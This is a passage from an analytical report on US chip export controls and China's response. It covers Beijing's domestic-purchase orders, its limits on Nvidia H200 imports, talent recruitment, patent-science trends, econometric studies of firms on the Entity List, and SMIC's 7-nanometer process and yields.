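### Orders to buy Chinese

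A chip fund can pay for a factory but cannot create demand for its products. Decades of official pressure to buy domestic chips had achieved little before the controls added the threat of a supply cutoff. CSIS regards that threat as the main reason that the plans of customers and Chinese suppliers began to match.

CSIS says the industry ministry also reportedly told telecom operators in 2024 to remove all foreign semiconductors from their networks by 2027. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story that April, described a narrower order covering the processors at the core of the networks, most of them from Intel and AMD. The narrower version is more believable because a mobile network contains thousands of kinds of chips, and Chinese replacements for some radio components remained scarce.

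The 2027 deadline predates the chip controls. In September 2022, a month before the countrywide controls, the agency that oversees China's central state companies told them to replace foreign software by 2027, according to an earlier Wall Street Journal report. In 2019, the party had ordered government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. The removal of foreign technology from state networks grew out of the Snowden affair and the Huawei listing, and it would serve a security purpose even if American chips were freely available. The US government has likewise paid small American carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment.

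Orders to chip plants are more closely connected to the controls. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials had begun requiring companies that wanted to build or expand a plant to show that at least half of the equipment would come from Chinese suppliers. The government had not published the rule. Officials usually rejected applications that fell short, but they were more lenient with the most advanced production lines, for which Chinese tools did not yet exist. Running the policy this way is sensible because it makes plants try Chinese machines that are nearly good enough without forcing them to use ones that would stop production.

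CSIS writes that Beijing has told companies to buy domestic chips and tools even when foreign ones are more advanced. The resulting costs don't appear in any budget. A plant that buys a slower etching machine produces less, and its customers pay higher prices. Totals of state spending understate China's effort by omitting these costs, but they also overstate it by including wasted money.

The orders also make it harder to say what the American controls achieved. A Chinese toolmaker that won customers in 2025 may owe them to Washington's ban or to Beijing's rule that half of a plant's machines must be Chinese. CSIS credits the controls but acknowledges that there are no comprehensive data on the shift to domestic suppliers. The credit is fair if Beijing would not have imposed the rule without the controls. But Beijing had been trying to raise the domestic share since 2014 and might eventually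 have issued stronger orders anyway.

### Turning down Nvidia

When Washington agreed to let China buy the H20 and then the H200, it created an unusually good test of balance-of-power theory. A state that was balancing would limit its purchases and accept slower AI development for a while so that its own chipmakers kept their customers, while one that only lacked chips would buy all it could get.

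On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales of its H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained hidden functions that could track it or shut it down. Nvidia said it did not. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they told the largest ones to stop ordering another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

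The H20 was easy to refuse because Nvidia had deliberately weakened it, but the H200 was much harder to turn down. CSIS reports that after Washington approved the H200's sale, Chinese officials encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and prepared a cap on imports of advanced AI chips.

In July 2026 officials relented a little, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s but would each have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Beijing wanted the companies to train new models on the H200s and rely more on Chinese processors to run them.

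ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies could therefore use many more American chips in data centers abroad than at home. This made Beijing's restraint less of a sacrifice than it looked, because it reserved the domestic market for Chinese chipmakers without giving up all the computing power. The American rule of November 2026 on data centers abroad has since made that compromise harder to maintain.

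By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). On the mainland, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or over $100,000 per chip, about three times the price a year before. American policy accounted for some of that premium, because buyers without a US license could not purchase the chips legally. But the ten companies that Washington had approved were limited mainly by their own government.

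The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at a low guess of $20,000 per chip, the company's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to late October would amount to only 120,000 chips, and hardly any had arrived by mid-July. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sales to China, or Reuters's two sources overstated the number. In both cases, the approved supply exceeded what Beijing let in.

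Nvidia disclosed in November that it had stopped shipping these chips, its forecast for the following quarter included no sales of them, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, would not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne. Beijing's refusal to approve large imports is the obvious explanation, but the decision may also have come partly from Nvidia. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". In early December there was still no sign that shipments had resumed.

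### Why Beijing held back

Chinese companies did not share their government's restraint. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, a workstation chip that Washington allows into China, at a list price of about $11,400 each. Nvidia warned its partners that they might receive only 5 to 10 percent of their orders, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Buyers who expect to receive a tenth of their order have reason to ask for more than they need, so the $35 billion total is inflated. Even so, companies content with Chinese alternatives would be unlikely to place such orders.

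The balancing account, unlike the simple liberal one, predicts this split between companies and government. But there are reasons besides balancing why Beijing might restrict a chip that its companies want.

Chinese officials may have appeared indifferent to the H200 as a bargaining tactic, to get Washington to offer something better, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips or relief on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese negotiators had reportedly sought in 2025. But the bluff would have been easy to see through, because American officials could read about Chinese companies paying triple for smuggled servers. Beijing also got no such concession in return for the limited approvals of July, as far as is publicly known.

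Beijing may also fear sabotage. In 2025, American lawmakers proposed requiring exported AI chips to be able to report their location, and Chinese officials cited such plans when they questioned Nvidia. This fear explains why Beijing would keep American chips out of government systems. In late 2025 it reportedly told data centers that had received state money to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Fear of sabotage explains the July approvals less well. DeepSeek and Alibaba train some of China's most valuable models, and a government that believed the H200 could be used to spy on its owner or be shut down remotely would be unlikely to let those companies train on it.

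The hardest alternative to rule out is ordinary protection of a young industry. Every H200 that a Chinese company runs is a sale that Huawei or another domestic chipmaker loses, and a trade ministry would also reserve the less demanding work for Chinese chips. Analysts quoted by Feng saw the July approvals as a way to ease a shortage in training while Chinese chipmakers developed better products. Under the test proposed earlier, a balancing state, unlike a protectionist one, keeps paying for worse products that it could safely replace with imports. That test is hard to apply here because officials in Beijing could hardly regard American supply as safe after the reversals over the H20, and the November halt would have confirmed their doubts.

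Copeland's theory explains this best. Beijing treated an American license as temporary, so it imported just enough to relieve the worst shortage. The episode gives less support to the idea that China wants self-reliance regardless of the consequences. When demand for computing power surged in 2026, Beijing became slightly more open to imports. In September the industry ministry asked companies about their plans to buy the RTX PRO 5500, which suggested that it might allow some purchases, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). That card would compete directly with Chinese chips for running AI models, so a government set on protecting those chips would have had little reason to ask.

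### Engineers and scientists

Chipmakers need skilled people as well as money and captive customers. China's best-known recruitment scheme, the Thousand Talents program, began in 2008, ten years before the ZTE ban. The party's Organization Department, which handles senior appointments, offered scientists abroad a post in China, research money and a large tax-free bonus. Many recruits were Chinese citizens who had earned doctorates in the United States. Officials stopped using the program's name in public in 2018, when American investigators began looking for scientists who had concealed their Chinese funding.

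Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang (2023) evaluated the branch for younger scientists in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents Program Been Successful in Recruiting and Nurturing Top-Caliber Scientists?* They found that it attracted good researchers but not, as a group, the very best. After returning, the recruits published more than comparable scientists who had stayed abroad. Most of the gain was in papers on which the returnee was the last author, usually the head of the laboratory. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to larger research teams and better funding. The program thus gave capable people their own laboratories sooner than Western universities would have.

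These results apply only loosely to chips. The engineers who raise the share of working chips on a wafer rarely publish, because their employers keep what they know secret. Chinese companies have had to hire them away from competitors. SMIC's most important recruit, Liang Mong-song, joined in 2017 after working for TSMC and Samsung. Huawei later hired former ASML employees, and former ASML engineers reportedly also worked on China's prototype EUV machine.

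After 2018 the government took a more direct part in this kind of hiring. Qiming, a successor to Thousand Talents overseen by the industry ministry, offered recruits help with buying a home and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000), Reuters reported in *China Quietly Recruits Overseas Chip Talent as US Tightens Curbs* (2023). Its recruits included specialists in sensitive fields such as semiconductors, whereas Thousand Talents had recruited in almost every science. Beijing kept an existing policy and directed it at the technologies Washington was restricting, much as it had with the chip fund.

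US policy sometimes helped China recruit scientists. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which prosecuted researchers over undisclosed ties to China, and many scientists of Chinese origin said it made them feel unwelcome. Some who went back may have been motivated more by a wish to leave the United States than by a Chinese offer. But the October 2022 limits on "U.S. persons" forced Chinese-born engineers with American passports to choose between their citizenship and their jobs at Chinese chip companies.

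Since October 2025, China has also offered a K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without a job offer. It was introduced just as the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, its main permit for skilled workers. The K visa might attract engineers from India or Pakistan, but Chinese workplaces mostly operate in Chinese and permanent residence is hard to obtain. The visa costs the Chinese government little, so it is only minor evidence of effort.

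Beijing has also tried to keep its own specialists at home. In early 2025 officials advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid trips to the United States, fearing that they would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. A government that expects a long contest would guard its experts, but the policy works against the recruitment drive because a Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of returning has to consider that it may be hard to leave again.

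### The science behind Chinese patents

Patents provide longer-term evidence of whether China depends on American knowledge. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, translated the titles and summaries of 6.7 million Chinese patents into English and searched them for scientific phrases that also appear in earlier research papers. They linked 6.4 million of the patents to 38 million papers. If a phrase in a patent also appears in 100 papers, 30 of them from China, China gets 30 percent of the credit for that phrase.

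On this measure, China's share of the science behind its own patents rose from 1 percent in 2000 to 26 percent in 2025. The American share fell from 32 to 17 percent, and China passed the United States in 2021. Chen and Esposito found a similar result when they counted only papers in leading journals, with China at 27 percent and the United States at 22. Chinese papers also led in semiconductors and AI, while American papers kept a small lead in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing.

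The term "self-reliance" overstates China's 26 percent share. Countries other than China and the United States account for 57 percent, so most of the science behind Chinese patents is still foreign, even if Washington controls less of it. The measure also depends on the number of papers published, so an idea that Americans published in 1990 counts increasingly as Chinese if Chinese laboratories go on to write hundreds of papers about it.

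Chen and Esposito therefore also looked at which country had used each phrase first. Of the ideas that were more than ten years old when they appeared in a patent, 41 percent came from the United States and 3 percent from China in 2025, and these shares had changed little over time. For newer ideas, China's share rose from 7 to 46 percent, while the American share fell from 21 to 12 percent.

China thus depends heavily on an old stock of American ideas, which no export control can take back, and much less on new ones. The 46 percent may be somewhat too high, because a phrase peculiar to Chinese scientists' English, or to machine translation, would turn up first in Chinese papers. Chen and Esposito compared Chinese patents with the American filings for the same inventions and found that wording made little difference to where phrases appear, but it could matter more for who used them first.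 Their collection of papers also ends in January 2024, so it misses the newest research behind the patents of 2024 and 2025.

They conclude that American attempts to slow China by restricting its access to science are becoming less effective. This conclusion does not easily apply to the chip controls, which restrict machines, software and finished chips. Anyone can read a paper on extreme ultraviolet light, but building a machine that uses it to print billions of transistors without a fault requires suppliers and practical skills that no paper or patent fully describes.

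The study also offers limited evidence about the effect of American pressure, because China's share had been growing since 2000 and overtook the American share a year before the countrywide chip controls. Richer universities, returning scientists and a rising number of Chinese papers can explain that growth without American pressure. For most of those years, Chinese scientists could also study at American universities and buy American laboratory equipment with few restrictions, so the growth is a poor guide to how well Chinese science would do without that access.

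## Statistical studies of Chinese firms hit by the controls

Chinese research was growing quickly before Washington imposed the controls, so national trends are a poor guide to their effects. Economists have therefore compared Chinese firms that lost access to American technology with similar firms that kept it. Some found that the affected firms did more research and filed more patents, while others found that they filed fewer patents or became much smaller. The results differ largely because the economists studied different firms and measured different things.

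### Comparing restricted and unrestricted firms

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, firms under a restriction spent an average of 50 million yuan a year on research before it and 80 million afterward. Research spending was growing across Chinese industry, so some of that increase would probably have happened without the restriction. To estimate the restriction's effect, an economist subtracts the increase at similar firms that faced no restriction.

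| Average research spending (million yuan) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted firms | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Comparison firms | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Estimated effect of the restriction | | | +10 |

The method assumes that, without the restriction, the two groups' spending would have grown by the same amount, even if it started at different levels. Nobody can observe that, so economists check whether the groups' spending moved in parallel in earlier years. Many also use matching, which pairs each restricted firm with an unrestricted one of similar size, productivity or patent history.

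The assumption fails if Washington picks firms because they are growing fast. Suppose the restricted firms would have reached 85 million yuan without the restriction. The restriction then cost them 5 million, but the calculation still shows a gain of 10 million.

### Importers and suppliers after the 2007 rule

Liu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying a rule that targeted goods rather than named firms. In 2006 BIS drafted a rule requiring American exporters to get a license for 77 kinds of goods if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. After public comments, BIS dropped 18 kinds and imposed the rule on the other 59 in June 2007. The team compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

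Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison firms. The drop was so large partly because small American exporters could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties, and many stopped selling to any that might. Imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so the Chinese firms made up only part of the loss by buying from other countries.

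The affected importers raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Applications related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 percent, and applications on other subjects by 41.6 percent. The increase for all applications is smaller than the increase for either group, which would be impossible if these were ordinary growth rates. Because many firms filed no patents in a typical year, the percentages were calculated using a transformation that behaves like a logarithm but also works for zero. They are approximate, and a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

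Some of the results also depend on the choice of comparison firms. When the team matched each affected importer with a closely similar firm, patents still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it. With another method, which required complete records for every firm, the increase in total patents was no longer significant either. The increase in patents related to the controlled goods was the most robust result.

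China's own policies may account for part of the difference. Electrical equipment was the largest category among the controlled goods, while the dropped goods included many optical and surgical instruments. Chinese electronics firms had their own reasons to patent more in those years. In 2008, one year after the rule, China began to tax approved high-tech firms at 15 percent instead of 25 if they spent a minimum share of revenue on research. If more importers of controlled goods qualified, they would have reported more research even without the American rule. The parallel trends before 2007 cannot rule this out, because the tax change came later.

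The result for Chinese suppliers is closer to the backfire mechanism, in which a ban on a foreign product gives its domestic competitors new customers. Chinese companies that made the controlled goods and sold to the affected importers filed 361 percent more patents related to those goods. By the study's figures, that was a rise from a tiny base, about one such patent a year for every 50 firms, to one for every 11. Their other patents did not rise significantly, which suggests they were working on replacements for the American goods in particular.

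However, the team identified suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. The sample would therefore include companies that became suppliers because they had invented a good replacement, but might omit those that tried and failed. This probably makes the increase look larger than it was.

### Research spending at firms on the Entity List

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, studied manufacturers listed on Chinese stock exchanges. They found that firms on the Entity List raised their R&D intensity (research spending relative to firm size) by 16.58 percent in the following year, but the extra research had little or no positive effect on the firms' innovation output.

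*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) used data on publicly traded manufacturing and information technology companies from 2015 to 2022 to compare firms on the Entity List with others that had similar productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and subsidies. Research spending by firms on the list did not change significantly, but their total assets fell by about 6 percent. Hayakawa and Yang suggest that earlier findings of higher R&D intensity may reflect shrinking firms rather than more research. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), the version published in *Economics and Politics*, reports the same results.

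Hayakawa and Yang's explanation probably covers only part of the difference. If research spending stays the same, a 6 percent fall in assets raises the ratio of research to assets by 6.4 percent. Assets would have to fall by about 14 percent to produce the increase that Hu and colleagues found. Hayakawa and Yang also mention that Hu and colleagues found an increase in research spending itself, although Hu and colleagues did not correct that result for how Washington chose the firms. When Hayakawa and Yang repeated their analysis with another method, the fall in assets was no longer statistically significant either.

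The most useful finding for balance-of-power theory is that firms received about 23 percent more in government subsidies in the year Washington put them on the Entity List. The increase was statistically significant among firms for which BIS normally refuses licenses, but not among those whose applications it decides case by case. Firms in the second group built up their inventories, probably because they could still buy American parts and feared losing access to them.

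Beijing thus sent more money to the firms that American measures hurt most, soon after each measure. A long-term industrial plan alone would not produce that timing, unless Washington happened to choose firms that Beijing was already about to support. The firms did not visibly spend more on research as a result, so the subsidies are better evidence that China was balancing against the United States than that the controls sped up its technology. Some of the money may have sustained research that firms would otherwise have cut.

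Hayakawa and Yang could follow most firms for only a year or so, which may be too short for a new research program. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, used data from 2010 to 2017 and found that the Entity List reduced innovation in the short term but led firms to spend more on research in the long run. They attributed the early decline partly to lower-quality imports and less overseas business. Their data end before 2018, when Washington began to use the list against large numbers of Chinese companies, so the effects since then could be different.

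### Fewer patents and fewer American partners

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), identified 182 Chinese firms from the Entity List in an international patent database. It compared those that Washington had added between 2013 and 2019 with firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. The listed firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than the comparison firms. With patents weighted by citations, the difference was 14 percent.

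The whole decline in patents came from firms that had worked with inventors in the United States before Washington put them on the list. Firms without such partners filed somewhat more patents than before. A co-inventor can pass on knowledge that a company can't buy as a product, and firms on the list had fewer American co-inventors on their later patents. They worked more with inventors in advanced Asian economies, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not enough to make up for the loss.

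The Entity List may not be the only cause of the fall in joint patents. The China Initiative's prosecutions could also have reduced joint patents at firms with American partners, whether or not those firms were on the list, and the comparison does not fully separate the two causes.

Firms that already had the most patents in their industries lost less, and so did firms in sectors where China was technologically closer to the United States. This fits the expectation that denial works better against a country far from the technological frontier. Cao and colleagues also found smaller declines among unlisted firms in the same technical fields. Perhaps these firms had learned from the restricted ones, or feared being restricted next.

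Cao and colleagues used patent citations to see which fields build on which others. They found that fields that relied on restricted technologies produced fewer patents, while fields that the restricted technologies relied on produced slightly more. If Washington restricts Chinese chipmakers, for example, companies that build products around their chips may innovate less, while companies that make tools for chip plants may innovate more. Judging whether the controls backfired therefore requires studying both kinds of firm.

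### Smaller firms that survive

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts to measure the damage. The three work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They searched a commercial database of company finances for 1,227 Chinese entries on the Entity List and found enough data from 2012 to 2024 on 149 firms, some publicly traded and some private.

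Over the five years after Washington put these firms on the Entity List, their revenue was on average 58 percent lower than predicted from the comparison firms. Employment was 33 percent lower and total assets were 36 percent lower. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020. Albertson and colleagues found no significant change in the solvency ratio, a measure of how well a firm can cover its debts. They concluded that the Entity List makes firms smaller but does not usually put them out of business.

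The conclusion about survival is weak because the sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after they went on the list, so it would leave out a firm that closed in the second year. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not tell a firm that had closed from one that had stopped publishing accounts.

Lost revenue may also overstate the harm to China. A company on the Entity List can move its business, engineers and patents to a new company that Washington has not listed, much as Huawei did when it sold Honor. The old company's revenue then collapses while the same people keep making the same product. The team had no systematic way to trace such moves.

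These companies are also not the ones that matter most for AI chips. The average firm in the sample had 637 employees before Washington restricted it. Huawei was apparently not included, since its roughly 200,000 employees would alone have pushed that average above 1,000. It is also missing from the studies of publicly traded companies because it is unlisted. Huawei's research spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang. A large, government-backed company can evidently respond very differently from a firm with a few hundred employees.

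### Who gained and lost the orders

When a Chinese company goes on an American export-control list, its American suppliers lose sales. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined 156 such suppliers. Over the 20 days after an announcement, their shares fell by 2.5 percent more than general market movements would explain, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total. In the following years, their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent compared with similar American exporters to China. They also dropped some Chinese customers that Washington had not restricted, and did not find enough new customers elsewhere to replace those they had lost.

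CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* replied to one of the study's authors that a missed sale matters less than American firms' competitive position relative to foreign firms. The objection is reasonable, because the $130 billion is a cost to American shareholders and helps China catch up only if the suppliers then innovate less. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant drop in the suppliers' capital investment, which suggests they protected their long-term plans.

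The restricted Chinese companies replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. This count does not measure the quality of the replacements, since a Chinese maker of etching tools and Applied Materials each count as one supplier. Still, the companies gave Chinese suppliers new contracts, which the backfire mechanism requires.

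Some of the business went to companies outside the United States that already supplied the restricted firms. Their revenue rose, especially if they were based in countries allied with Washington. Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML, which sold Chinese companies more lithography machines until the Dutch government limited its exports. Such sales reduce the harm to China but also take orders that might have gone to Chinese toolmakers. The sales depend on how far American rules reach. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, reported that Huawei's Japanese suppliers exported less in 2020, after Washington extended its chip restrictions on Huawei to products from third countries.

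Investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit from the controls. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, studied 46 publicly traded Chinese companies on the Entity List. Around the announcements, shares in their Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48 percent relative to the market, while shares in their American suppliers fell by 2.93 percent. This is better evidence than an executive's speech because investors had their own money at stake. But share prices reflect expected profits, and a supplier with less foreign competition can earn more by raising its prices without improving its product.

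Three researchers at Peking University found that innovation increased after the restrictions at the restricted companies, at 126 of their Chinese suppliers, and at 413 competitors that had imported the same American goods. Innovation declined at the American suppliers, contrary to the CSIS study of thirty firms, which found no harm. If that decline holds up, slower American progress would explain part of any narrowing of the gap between the two countries.

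### Why the findings conflict

Banning sales of a product creates different incentives from banning sales to a company. The 2007 rule cut many Chinese importers off from a few American goods, but they could still buy other American products and work with American engineers. A Chinese company that developed a substitute could hope to sell it to all of those importers. The Entity List cuts one company off from nearly all American goods, while its competitors can still buy them. The restricted company loses more, but its potential Chinese suppliers gain fewer customers. Restrictions on goods are therefore more likely than restrictions on companies to encourage innovation. Liu and colleagues note that foreign industries also innovated more after China cut its rare-earth exports in 2010.

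The chip controls combine both types. The October 2022 controls apply to goods and to all of China, which should give Chinese toolmakers a much larger protected market than a ban on Huawei alone. But they also cover equipment and expertise for which China had no close substitute in 2022, whereas the goods in the 2007 rule were easier to replace.

The studies agree more about suppliers than about the restricted firms. Chinese suppliers patented more after the 2007 rule, gained contracts in the New York Fed data and rose in value on the stock market, and the World Bank team found a small increase in the fields that restricted technologies build on. Results for the restricted firms range from more patents to fewer.

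Liu, Ruan and Zheng reach different conclusions about restricted firms than Cao and colleagues, although both studies examined patents and the Entity List. Liu, Ruan and Zheng's Peking University sample contains only publicly traded companies, which are often large and can raise money by selling shares. Cao and colleagues also included private companies, and their main comparison leaves out firms that Washington listed after 2019. Beijing had less time to organize help for the firms listed earlier. These differences could explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested this by applying both methods to the same companies.

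State ownership also matters. After the 2007 rule, private firms accounted for most of the increase in innovation, though the sample had too few state-owned firms to draw a reliable conclusion about them. In the Peking University study, state-owned firms led the increase among suppliers and competitors, and Hu and colleagues also found a stronger effect on research at state-owned firms. The 2007 response looked like private companies adapting to a shortage, while the response to the Entity List looks more like a government directing the companies it owns, as Taliaferro's theory of state mobilization would predict. However, state-owned firms are also under more pressure to report the progress officials want to see.

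American tariffs make all the results after 2018 harder to interpret. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, found that a tariff increase of 10 percentage points reduced patent filings at publicly traded Chinese firms by 10.88 percent and their research spending by 9.51 percent. If firms on the Entity List also exported more to the United States than the comparison firms did, tariffs could have caused some of the damage found by Cao and colleagues and by Albertson and colleagues. But Li, Liu and Yuan (2025), in *The Effect of the U.S.–China Trade War on Chinese Corporate Innovation*, found that higher tariffs were associated with more research spending at publicly traded manufacturers, which they attribute to firms trying to escape tougher competition. Economists therefore don't know whether ignoring tariffs makes the Entity List look more harmful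 or less.

### What patents and research budgets measure

Chinese firms have had reasons to file patents besides protecting their inventions. Many local governments paid companies for patent applications until Beijing began to end the practice in 2021, and patents help a firm qualify for the lower high-tech tax rate. A firm that gets a larger subsidy after being put on the Entity List also needs something to show the officials who approved the subsidy.

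Liu and colleagues also counted different types of patent from Cao and colleagues, which could account for part of the difference between their results. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents, while Liu and colleagues' main results on the 2007 rule also included utility models, a cheaper form of protection for small improvements. China grants utility models without the full examination that an invention patent requires. To check for copied technology, Liu and colleagues looked separately at invention patents that the Chinese patent office had granted, and these increased as well. Worthless applications are therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but an examiner judges whether an idea is new, not whether it will work reliably in a factory.

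Weighting patents by citations helps identify important inventions, but it can introduce error. American companies that stop working with a firm on the Entity List may also stop reading and citing its patents. The firm's inventions would then seem to get worse even if their quality had not changed.

Patents can also miss progress, because chipmakers usually keep secret the exact temperatures, gas flows and cleaning steps that keep defects low. A company under American restrictions has even more reason to keep such details secret, because a detailed patent could help BIS work out which foreign machines it uses.

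Research spending avoids some of these problems, but it measures effort rather than results. An engineer who redesigns a phone around a missing American part is doing research, though success may only return the company to where it was. This could be why Hu and colleagues found more research but hardly any more innovation. Part of the increase in Huawei's research budget must have paid for similar work, so not all of it can be counted as progress that the controls brought forward.

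### From firms to the whole country

Researchers cannot simply scale up a difference between restricted and unrestricted firms to the whole country. If ten engineers leave an unrestricted company for a restricted one, the gap between the two companies changes by twenty engineers, but China has gained none. Subsidies can have the same effect when a local government takes money from one firm to rescue another. A study would then find that the restriction increased research, although the national total had stayed the same.

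Difference-in-differences can also understate the effect of the controls. Many Chinese companies that were not on the Entity List began to look for domestic parts after seeing what had happened to ZTE and Huawei. If the controls led both restricted and unrestricted firms to do more research, the method would subtract the shared increase and show no effect. Hayakawa and Yang raise this possibility for their own results. Their finding that research did not rise at restricted firms relative to others is therefore compatible with a large national response.

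The October 2022 controls are especially hard to study this way because they apply to every Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, leaving no unrestricted Chinese plant for comparison. Plants that make older chips are a poor substitute because the controls changed them too, as Chinese companies put more money into the kinds of chips they could still make. Foreign plants also differ too much, since TSMC and Samsung have different customers and better machines. The data are too old as well. The studies of research spending use data that end in 2022 at the latest, and although Albertson and colleagues have accounts up to 2024, their three-year requirement excludes firms that Washington listed in 2023 or 2024.

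Averages across firms are a poor measure of progress at the frontier. If 99 Chinese companies fail to replace an American tool and one succeeds, the average result is failure, but the successful company may be able to supply the whole country. A hundred toolmakers can also file more patents without bringing China closer to 3-nanometer chips if none of them can build a working EUV machine.

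## Chips, chipmaking equipment and AI accelerators made in China

By 2026 Chinese companies supplied roughly half of the AI accelerators sold in China. But Huawei, the largest of them, was on course to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Many of Huawei's chips also contain foreign parts, so that figure overstates China's domestic capacity.

### SMIC's 7-nanometer chips

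SMIC has shipped 7-nanometer chips since 2022 and is now on the third version of the process, N+3. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, the STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes with N+3. They found that it packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometer process that is now several generations old. SMIC did this without EUV machines, by exposing the same layers repeatedly with DUV light and rearranging the transistors to save space. N+3's narrowest wire spacing is about 10 percent tighter than that of Intel's latest laptop chips, but the team calls this comparison cherry-picked because SMIC's way of reaching that density makes the process more complicated and the chips less efficient.

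Apple's low-power phone core does 20 percent more work on a standard test than Huawei's fastest core, while using 1 watt to Huawei's 4.5. Part of this efficiency gap comes from Apple's better designs, and the rest comes from TSMC's newer manufacturing processes.

Huawei was once the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process, and in 2020 it and Apple were among the first companies to use TSMC's 5-nanometer process. Five years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei was making its best phone processor on SMIC's N+3 process, which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found significantly less dense than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung.

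N+3 also relies on foreign equipment, which SMIC bought before 2022 and uses alongside some domestic tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*. If the machines wear out or lose foreign maintenance, output could fall even though the plant and its engineers are Chinese.

SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. An analyst at TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges" because each repeated exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the last. Large chips suffer most, since a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is

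Y = e^(−DA),

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the chip. The research group Epoch AI gives an illustration in which 70 percent of Kirin chips, at 137 square millimeters each, work. With the same density of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter chips would.

The formula helps explain why Huawei switched to smaller pieces of silicon, or dies, in its newer AI accelerator. The Ascend 910C, its best accelerator of 2025, combined two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. On Epoch AI's assumption, the yield would be about 18 percent for the larger dies and 35 percent for the smaller ones, so Huawei would get roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer. True yields could be quite different, partly because chipmakers can still use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged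 sections.

SMIC also has too little capacity for its most advanced chips. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider this a more immediate problem for China than chip design. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's plants as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, when its quarterly revenue first passed $3 billion.

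SMIC's revenue is a poor guide to how many advanced chips it makes. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, 90.8 percent of it from China. But Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that the AI-related products SMIC's co-chief executive credited for the rise were controllers, specialty memory and a type of chip used mainly to manage power. AI servers need many such chips, and plants can make most of them on older processes.

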